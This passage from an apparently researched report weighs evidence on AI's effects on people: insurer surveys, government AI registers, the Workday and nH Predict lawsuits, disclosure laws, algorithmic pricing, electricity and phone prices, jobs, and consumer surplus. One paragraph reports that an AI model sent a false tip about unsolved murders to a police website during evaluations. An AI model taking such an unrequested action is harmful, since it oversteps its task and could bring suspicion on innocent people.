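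The organisations in these studies are probably not typical either, because a firm that doubts its software has little reason to let economists test it. PSG, for example, was testing its own product. Ordinary organisations that use AI could still produce better evidence than they usually do. Odisha's phone system could not call every area at once, so the state chose at random which areas would get calls first, which gave researchers a comparison group. A hospital chain that installs a scoring tool one site at a time could also choose the order at random.

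## Court cases, official registers and regulators' surveys

Few insurers, employers or government offices run trials of the software they use to make decisions about people. Most of what outsiders know about this software comes from records these organisations are legally required to produce, such as answers to a regulator's questions or documents in a lawsuit.

### What insurers tell their regulators

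US states regulate insurance, and their chief regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC began surveying insurers about AI in 2021, one type of insurance at a time. The car, home and life figures below include companies that were only planning to use AI or looking into it.

| Insurers | Report published | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
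| Car | December 2022 | Using AI, planning to, or planning to explore it | 88% |
| Home | August 2023 | Using AI or interested in it | 70% |
| Life | December 2023 | Using AI or interested in it | 58% |
| Health | May 2025 | Using AI now | 84% |

The dates and the car insurance figure, which is based on 193 companies, come from the NAIC's page *Artificial Intelligence*. The trade site InsuranceNewsNet reported the home insurance figure, and Hilton (2023) reported the life insurance figure in *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*. Sixteen states ran the health insurance survey, according to NAIC (2025).

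The 88% and the 84% measure different things. The 88% includes car insurers that have no AI but plan to look into it next year. The 84%, for health insurers, covers only current use, but under a wider definition of AI. The regulators' memo, NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), explains that the health survey deliberately included generalized linear models, which the car and home surveys had left out.

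A generalized linear model is a statistical formula of a kind that insurers have used for decades. An analyst chooses the factors, and the formula estimates from past claims how much each one matters. If a car policy has a base price of $800, a driver under 25 might carry a factor of 1.5 and a rural address a factor of 0.9:

800 × 1.5 × 0.9 = $1,080

An older insurance formula might combine one factor for a driver's age with another for where they live, and a clerk could explain the resulting price to a customer. A newer machine-learning model might detect that young rural drivers cost more than the two factors suggest, and set a price that no short formula explains. Under the health survey's definition, an insurer that used only the older method could count as an AI user. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, covers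 93 companies, so its headline figure of 84% using AI represents about 78 companies. That figure doesn't separate the old formulas from the new models.

The NAIC told New York legislators that AI tools are already widespread in parts of the insurance business beyond pricing, and car insurers most often reported using them to handle claims.

The regulators published only combined results for samples of insurers, so a policyholder can't look up her own company. The results also don't show how many people paid more or lost a claim because of a model. Regulators planned a 2026 pilot of a method for examining individual insurers' AI systems, despite heavy criticism from trade groups (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*).

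### Government registers

US federal agencies, with limited exceptions, must list their uses of AI every year and publish the entries they can release, according to the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the lists. The requirement began with a 2020 executive order, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, and Congress has since put it into law.

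The latest edition of the US federal inventory of AI uses came out on 14 April 2026 and covers 56 agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the number of uses rose from 1,757 to 3,611 in a year. About half of the 3,611 (1,818) were in operation or in a pilot. When FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked whether the growth came from new uses or better reporting, the Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's list had grown far more than most.

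Agencies' reporting was poor at first but has improved. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies' earlier inventories and recommended that 15 of them add missing information or bring their data into line with the guidance. Agencies must now mark "high-impact" uses, which need extra safeguards, but FedScoop found that this category covers slightly different uses from the one it replaced, and that the government had not published its reporting instructions as it had in the past. Agencies also differ widely in how many high-impact uses they disclose, and a small number may reflect either cautious use of AI or reluctance to disclose it.

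Some of the AI uses with the most at stake for the public are the hardest to find out about. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department describes its own list of uses as incomplete because laws and policies restrict what it can share. The FBI listed 50 uses, 27 of them in law enforcement, and marked nine as high-impact, including facial recognition. A count of uses gives these high-impact systems the same weight as minor office tools. For example, the U.S. International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft products that sort email and draft documents for at most 100 staff.

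The federal inventory also leaves out state and local government, which runs most police departments and unemployment offices. It does not cover what private companies do when they deliver a public programme, such as their use of nH Predict.

The UK's register holds more detail about each tool. Under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central departments must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff can overrule it. Departments can withhold material on grounds such as national security. The duty did not originally cover councils and police forces, though they can publish records. The form has space to report how often officials use a tool, but it doesn't require them to report how many people lost a benefit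 after a high risk score, or how many of those decisions were wrong.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, which applicants usually see as the form on an employer's careers page.

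The dispute concerns three Workday features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider. Workday told the court that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, which suggests that they use machine learning rather than fixed rules. It also said that each employer decides whether to switch them on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's filings.

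In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval to a group action on the age claim, so that other applicants could receive notice and choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 a ruling allowed claims under California law to go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). Neither ruling included a finding that the software discriminates.

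According to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up the age group, which would leave its members to sue individually. Workday also opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, saying these classes would include millions of applicants. The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000 applicants. Applicants would struggle to provide that evidence, because employers don't normally send scores to the people they reject.

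Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If this is right, fewer than one in five of those employers were using the disputed AI, and an online application form is poor evidence that AI screened anyone. But the comparison is a weak defence of the software, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. If employers without the feature interviewed 4% of older applicants and employers with it interviewed 2%, nearly every older applicant would report a rejection from both, even though the employers with the feature were half as likely to interview them.

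Detecting a difference like that requires the applicants' ages. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages, so their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on cause. The effect of AI interviews in the Philippines could be measured because applicants were randomly assigned, which cannot be done after the fact. Three years into the case, the public record contains no measurement of how the software affected older applicants' chances.

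### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' versions of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Most of their members are in the age group that uses chatbots least. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), written by a critic of health insurers. Lokken's estate and other families sued in November 2023.

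Their complaint concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the families' allegations, and UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account.

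| Question | The families | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| What is the program for? | Fixing how much care the insurer will cover | Planning a patient's discharge and scheduling reviews |
| Who refuses coverage? | The program, in place of doctors | Only doctors, who do not rely on the program |
| How free are the staff? | They must follow it or risk dismissal | Nurses and therapists use their own judgment; they can approve care but not refuse it |

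In his February 2025 opinion, the judge noted that UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. The company may have meant only that it didn't use the program to refuse coverage, because a year later it explained in detail how its care coordinators, who number about 2,000, work with it. Coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review a patient's case. They then either approve a longer stay or pass the case to one of about 122 doctors.

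Even on UnitedHealth's account, the program could affect what happens to a patient. If it predicts that a woman will be ready to go home on day 17, a coordinator might review her case on day 15 and send it to a doctor, who ends her coverage. If it had predicted day 30, the coordinator might not have reviewed her case for another two weeks. A doctor would have made the decision in both cases, but the program would have influenced its timing.

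The court has not decided which account is true. The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, and let two claims about breach of contract continue. At that stage, the judge had to treat the families' allegations as true. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors make the decisions. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and what the company expected to gain from it, but left the program's role in coverage decisions for later (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026)).

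On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add the defence that customers can't sue over prices a regulator has accepted. It also told the two sides to propose later deadlines. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had scheduled the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

The new defence responds to one of the families' ways of calculating damages. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for insurance that promised decisions by people. A victory on that basis would show that UnitedHealth broke its promise to customers, but not how many patients went home too early.

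### The 90% figure

The complaint in the nH Predict lawsuit alleges that more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, which many accounts report as a 90% error rate. Potter adds that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed. The other 99,800 refusals would not get the same review, so on these numbers alone the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true share lower than 90%, but frail patients may give up even when they are in the right.

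Appeals often succeed across Medicare Advantage, not only in cases involving nH Predict. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation (approval needed before treatment) and refused 3.2 million, according to Potter. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. These figures suggest that insurers refuse too much care, but they can't show that AI is the reason, because they cover all the insurers and all kinds of treatment, whatever software was involved.

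### The Senate's inquiry

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined the same decisions using documents from three large insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's refusals of prior authorisation rose every year while it was automating the process, according to Axios (2024). Judge Elkins cites the report's finding that UnitedHealthcare's refusals to cover care following a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

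The investigators had the insurers' own documents, so the rise in refusals is much better evidence than anything in the complaint. Its cause is less certain, because UnitedHealthcare took on naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as its software, and any of these could have led to more refusals. UnitedHealth also says that its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation, and that coordinators stopped using it for those reviews in May 2023. Lokken's case was different because his insurer ended a stay it had already approved.

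The committee found signs that the insurers wanted to refuse more of this care with or without the software, because the care is expensive. If so, the software may have made an existing policy cheaper to carry out. That would still be an effect of AI on patients, but a different insurer could use the same program to find people who need a longer stay.

In July 2026 the committee's senior Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, and the Republican Josh Hawley wrote to the three insurers again. The health department's inspector general had just reported on how insurers use prior authorisation to refuse care after a hospital stay, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal). In their letter to UnitedHealthcare, the senators contrasted the insurers' claims that they had reduced the burden on patients with the inspector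 general's more recent data (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026).

The public may never learn whether nH Predict is AI in a strict sense. The families call it AI, while UnitedHealth calls it a "data-driven care support tool". Its estimates, based on similar past patients, could come from a machine-learning model or from a formula like the car insurer's, and Judge Elkins ruled that UnitedHealth need not hand over the program's data, rules or source code. Cigna, another insurer, faces a lawsuit over PxDx, a system that allegedly let its doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. PxDx matches procedures against a list of diagnoses, which doesn't require machine learning. Whether a system uses machine learning matters little to a patient with an unpaid bill, but it does matter to anyone citing these cases as evidence about modern AI.

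### Which decisions end up in court

A decision reaches a court only if someone suspects that software played a part in it, has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and finds a lawyer willing to take the case. Lawyers look for complaints that many people share, which is one reason rent-setting software has attracted lawsuits. People who got a job or a longer hospital stay because of an AI score have no reason to sue. Court records therefore contain a far larger share of harmful decisions than a random sample would, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI hurts people.

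These sources also miss harms, because people can't complain about a score they never learn about. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but a false tip that reached a detective could bring suspicion on someone who has never used AI. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

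Medicare Advantage offers a model for better records. It has figures for every stage, from requests to refusals to appeals, so researchers can calculate how often insurers refuse care and how often patients who appeal succeed. If insurers also had to mark the decisions in which a program played a part, researchers could compare the rates of refusal and reversal with and without it. The comparison would be weaker evidence than a trial, since insurers might use the program for harder cases, but it would cover millions of patients, not only those who found a lawyer.

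### What disclosure rules have produced

New York City tried to make employers publish some of the numbers missing from the Workday case. Its Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023, requires an employer that screens applicants with an automated tool to hire an independent auditor to test the tool every year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell applicants about the tool.

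The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. A low ratio can be a sign of bias but doesn't prove it, because the groups may differ in experience. The law requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability, so even a fully compliant audit would not have tested the age claim against Workday.

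In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's law on automated hiring tools and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The others may have broken the law, but many may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs was exempt. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers first decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company uses no AI or has ignored the law.

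Mills reports that violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, but the city has done little to find them. New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The European Union's AI Act reaches further, treating AI as high-risk when organisations use it to choose job applicants, decide who qualifies for public benefits, or price life and health insurance, among other purposes. Organisations that use these systems to help make decisions about people will have to tell them so, and public bodies will have to register their use in an EU database. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the part AI played in it. These duties could give a person like Joan or Derek Mobley,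 who has no way to detect a score, a first piece of evidence.

The EU has postponed these duties, so they have not produced any evidence yet. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

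The Act also exempts a system on the high-risk list from most of the duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people don't qualify. This exemption may matter as much as the delay. Workday and UnitedHealth both argue in court that people make the decisions and the software only helps. European companies will be able to make a similar argument, and they will be the first to assess whether their own systems qualify.

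## Prices, jobs and the value of AI to households

AI can harm or benefit people through the prices they pay and the jobs on offer, as well as through the decisions about individuals that appear in registers and lawsuits. Its effects on prices and jobs are hard to trace because rents, electricity bills and hiring change for many reasons at once. The strength of the evidence depends on how well a study separates AI from the other causes.

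### Software that sets prices

Germany requires petrol stations to report every price change, and software that sets their prices automatically became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues used the price data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had no list of the stations using the software, so they assumed that a station had installed it if it abruptly began to change prices more often and react faster to rivals.

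A station might buy the software because its trade was already improving, which would make the software look more profitable than it was. The researchers therefore relied on how widely each brand had adopted it, since a decision at a brand's headquarters has little to do with conditions at one station. Margins (the gap between the price and the cost of the fuel) rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at stations without any. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had the software. In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose 28% where there were two stations and both had adopted the software, and the rise took about a year to appear.

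If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped isolated stations too, so the pattern points to weaker competition. The delay would be consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. The cost to a driver is small but hard to avoid. If a station keeps 8 cents on each litre, a 28% rise in that margin adds about 2 cents a litre, or a little over €1 for a 50-litre tank.

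Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, later showed that fixed rules, which involve no learning, can raise prices too. If one retailer checks its rivals every hour and automatically matches any price cut, the rivals have little to gain from cutting. The German software counts as AI if it learned from data, as at least one supplier said its product did. But the researchers who studied its effects never examined the software itself, and a simple rule to match the station across the road could have produced similar results.

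Rent-setting software fits the definition better. RealPage, an American company, trains models on landlords' lease records to recommend a rent for each flat, so its software is AI, though not generative AI. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, mainly over its use of private data from competing landlords. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 bars RealPage from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, lets it train models on that data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and requires it to accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

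Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared buildings whose managers adopted rent-setting software with others in the same markets between 2005 and 2019. Adopters raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, as a well-informed landlord would. But where more landlords used the software, rents were higher even in buildings without it, so the software could raise rents for tenants whose own landlords did not use it. The researchers estimated that this coordination among landlords cost tenants about $25 a month per flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 in 2024. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under full competition, so they are less certain than the finding that adopters' rents moved differently.

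Neither study can show whether two customers pay different prices for the same thing at the same moment. Consumer Reports and two partner groups tested this in 2025 on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. They had 437 volunteers add identical items from the same shop to their baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Differences in cost can't explain these gaps, because the shop, item and time were the same.

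Instacart said the prices came from random tests, not personal data, and it ended the tests that December. Random tests don't require AI, although Instacart had bought its pricing software from a company that marketed it as AI. The volunteers' baskets can't show whether anyone paid more over a year, since a shopper randomly given a high price for eggs may get a low one for bread.

### Data centres and electricity bills

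AI's demand for power also affects prices. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by 2032. Running constantly at full load, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what all American homes use now.

New demand for electricity can raise or lower a household's bill. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents for each. Data centres then buy another 2 billion. If the grid has spare capacity and spends only $100 million more a year on equipment, the price falls to 9.2 cents ($1.1 billion ÷ 12 billion). If it spends $300 million more, the price rises to 10.8 cents for every household on the grid.

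Researchers have found evidence that growing electricity demand can raise prices or help hold them down. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024. States where demand grew faster tended to have smaller increases in their average electricity price, as can happen when the grid has spare capacity. The comparison covers all kinds of new demand and averages prices across all customers, so households could still have paid more while large users paid less.

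Data centres appear to have raised electricity costs in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available when demand peaks, and electricity suppliers recover the cost from their customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor calculated what the auction would have cost without existing and expected data centres, and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total, or 63%, to them.

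For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak, the charge at $270 comes to about $16 a month:

0.002 megawatts × $270 × 30.4 days = $16.42

The monitor estimates that data centres account for about $10 of that. The household pays it whether or not anyone at home uses AI, although regulated rates can delay the increase or spread it over time.

The two results are compatible because the state comparison covers years when most grids had spare capacity, while the auction shows what happens when one runs short. The auction calculation is the better guide for people in PJM's area, because it changes one thing and holds the rest constant. But it measures data centres, which also store photos and stream films, so the AI share is smaller than 63%. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, also argued that electricity prices would probably have been lower without the AI boom,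 according to Fortune (2025).

### Memory chips and the price of a phone

Phones and AI data centres both need memory chips, which a few manufacturers make. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity, according to a December forecast by the market research firm IDC, summarised in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Phone makers compete for what is left and pass on the cost.

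IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. The table combines IDC's December forecast with its August one, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The 2025 price and the shipments for 2025 and 2026 follow from IDC's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped worldwide | about 1,270 million | about 1,090 million | 953 million |
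| Average price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | | 180 million |

The 29% doesn't mean that the same phone costs 29% more. As GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out, the average also rises when cheap models disappear and nothing else changes. Phones under $200 made up about 42% of shipments in 2025, and IDC expects them to make up 19% in 2027. If the cheap phones cost $150 on average, the rest must have averaged about $676 in 2025. With the new mix and the old prices, the 2027 average would be:

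(0.19 × 150) + (0.81 × 676) = $576

The change in mix accounts for $121 of the $227 increase over two years, or about half. But that change is itself partly a price rise, because a phone that goes from $190 to $220 drops out of the cheap group. Gangwar reports that IDC expects phone makers to raise prices by 10% to 30%, which is closer to what someone would notice when replacing a phone with its successor.

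Buyers of the cheapest phones are probably the worst affected. A family that would have spent $150 may have to spend more than $200 or keep an old phone that no longer gets security updates. Many of these buyers live in countries where few people use AI.

IDC attributes higher phone prices to memory costs based on its knowledge of the industry, not a statistical test, but the pattern of sales supports this explanation. Shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). If phones had become more expensive because people wanted them more, sales would have risen. Prices rose while sales fell, which points to higher costs, although tariffs or shipping could also raise costs.

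Apple also raised the prices of its MacBooks and iPads by 17% to 25% in June, citing demand for memory and storage, according to Charles Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (2026). Companies have an interest in blaming their suppliers, but economists at the New York Fed also found that AI demand had pushed up memory prices and that the costs were reaching consumer electronics, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026).

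Consumer prices for software and accessories were also 17% higher in June than a year earlier, the largest rise on record. AI's role in this rise is less certain. Carollo and colleagues suggest it may be partly due to AI features that companies have added to their software, in which case people are paying for AI they did not ask for. They judge that AI's combined effect on prices was large enough to raise headline inflation.

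Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025. For a household that spends $60,000 a year, that raises annual costs by about $120 each year, on top of the previous years' increases. But his index of AI combines patents, investment, computing equipment and data centres since 2007, so it covers much that has nothing to do with chatbots. Because the index mostly rose over those 18 years, the estimate may also include the effects of other things that rose over the same period.

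### Call centres

Call-centre workers can lose work to AI without using it. Global employment in call centres is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

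To separate the effect of AI from that of a general slump, Revelio compared call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two grew together until the release of ChatGPT. Since then, office work has kept growing while call centres have stalled or shrunk. A recession in those countries would have hurt both, so something specific to call centres must have changed. That could be AI, customers solving more problems in apps, or companies moving calls between countries. Revelio says the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots, and its data do not show whether chatbots caused it.

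Figures from the Philippines, one of the largest providers of call-centre work, seem to show the opposite. The industry's trade association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact centres and business process management in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million. The economist JC Punongbayan cites these figures in his Straits Times column, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), but warns that totals can't isolate AI's effect, because hiring might have been stronger without it. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping the offshore industry to expand.

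Both sets of figures may be right. The Philippine figures include back-office work, such as processing claims, and stop at the end of 2025. Revelio found that the decline started in high-income countries, and a company that closes a call centre in Ohio may move some of the calls to Manila. The same closures could therefore contribute to both growth in the Philippines and a worldwide fall.

AI can also reduce employment by helping agents work faster, even if it handles no calls itself. In the customer support study described earlier, agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, a company would need about 13% fewer agents (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15), though it would need more if cheaper service brought in enough new clients. The Philippine outsourcing industry has lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million.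 Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects a target that was always too ambitious, and says American proposals to discourage offshoring may also be holding back investment.

People who leave call-centre work seldom move to better jobs. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher, according to Revelio. Half found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

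### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the monthly payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Software development and customer service were near the top. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed, while experienced workers' employment held steady.

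The 16% estimate accounts for changes that affect a whole firm. If a company with falling sales hires fewer young programmers and fewer young warehouse staff, the drop cancels out. Only differences between the two groups within the same firms affect the estimate.

The latest revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, follows the records to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. If the exposed group had kept pace, 100 jobs would have become 110, but they became 89:

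1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19%

More than half of the 19-point gap comes from jobs that disappeared, and the rest from growth that didn't happen. By the same measure, the gap was 15% a year earlier. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals, and it was concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to replace tasks. The researchers found no widespread job loss across the economy.

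The researchers say their data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and when they adjust for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening after interest rates peaked. However, it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and ADP's data show a larger gap than national surveys do. With the revised data, the estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the calculation, which weakens the 2025 version's best argument.

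Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in unemployment and did not find it. They used the government's monthly household survey and focused on June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 always rises in summer, so they compared it with earlier summers. They also compared its change with the change among older graduates and among young people without degrees, since a weak economy would affect all of them. Neither comparison showed a significant increase. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026 either.

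The studies measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café does not appear in the payroll data for exposed occupations but counts as employed in the household survey. AI could therefore keep graduates out of a career without raising unemployment. The household survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so a modest rise in their unemployment could go undetected.

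Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. Firms may have moved such jobs abroad or become less willing to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors disagree, saying remote work can't explain the gap they found. Their payroll study is good evidence that young people are losing ground in occupations exposed to AI, and moderate evidence that AI is one of the reasons. Together, the two findings don't support forecasts of mass unemployment among graduates by 2026.

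Young adults use chatbots more than any other age group, so many of those affected use them. But an applicant who has never opened a chatbot faces the same shortage of openings.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Economists weigh these costs against the benefits of free services. They usually measure those benefits by consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it. A free service has no price to observe, so researchers ask how much money people would want to give it up.

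Suppose four people use a free chatbot and would want $1, $5, $14 and $380, respectively, to go without it for a month. Their surplus adds up to $400, of which one enthusiast accounts for $380. The average is $100, but the median is only $9.50.

People find it hard to say how much money they would accept to give up a service, so a survey offers each person one amount, chosen at random, and asks for a yes or no. Those who refuse $50 value the service at more than $50. The economist Avinash Collis presented the results of a survey about generative AI in 2024. When offered $1, 55.9% of users preferred to keep it. The share was 42.1% at $20, 27.5% at $150 and 12.2% at $400.

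The average value per user comes from adding up the share of users who would refuse at every price. Between $150 and $400, about 20% of users on average would still refuse, so that range adds 0.20 × $250, or about $50 per user. The table shows the same calculation for each range, assuming that the share who would refuse falls at a constant rate between the prices in the survey.

| Range of payments | Average share who would refuse | Contribution to the average value |
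|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 | 78% | $0.78 |
| $1 to $20 | 46% | $8.77 |
| $20 to $55 | 35% | $12.34 |
| $55 to $150 | 28% | $26.55 |
| $150 to $400 | 20% | $49.63 |
| Total | | $98.07 |

Collis's own figure is $98 a month, or $97 billion a year across 82.3 million American users. Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published that estimate in 2025 and compared it with about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Half of the $97 billion comes from people in the last row, who would turn down $150 a month. Answers to a hypothetical question are least reliable at such sums, because nobody had to pay anything or give up the service.

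The full study, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), repeated the survey with larger samples. In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month and the median was about $11.40. Multiplying the average by 115 million users gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The latest update, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase since then came from growth in the number of users.

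The total could be too low, because the researchers cap the value at $500 a month and 12% of users refused even that. It could also be too high, because people who answer paid online surveys may use AI more than other users do, and frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high value. About a quarter of the people in the March survey had access to a paid subscription. If the same were true of all 115 million users, about one in seven Americans aged 18 to 64 would have access. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card records covering 174 million consumers and found that only 2.9% paid for a major generative AI service in April 2026. Some people have access through an employer or a relative, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

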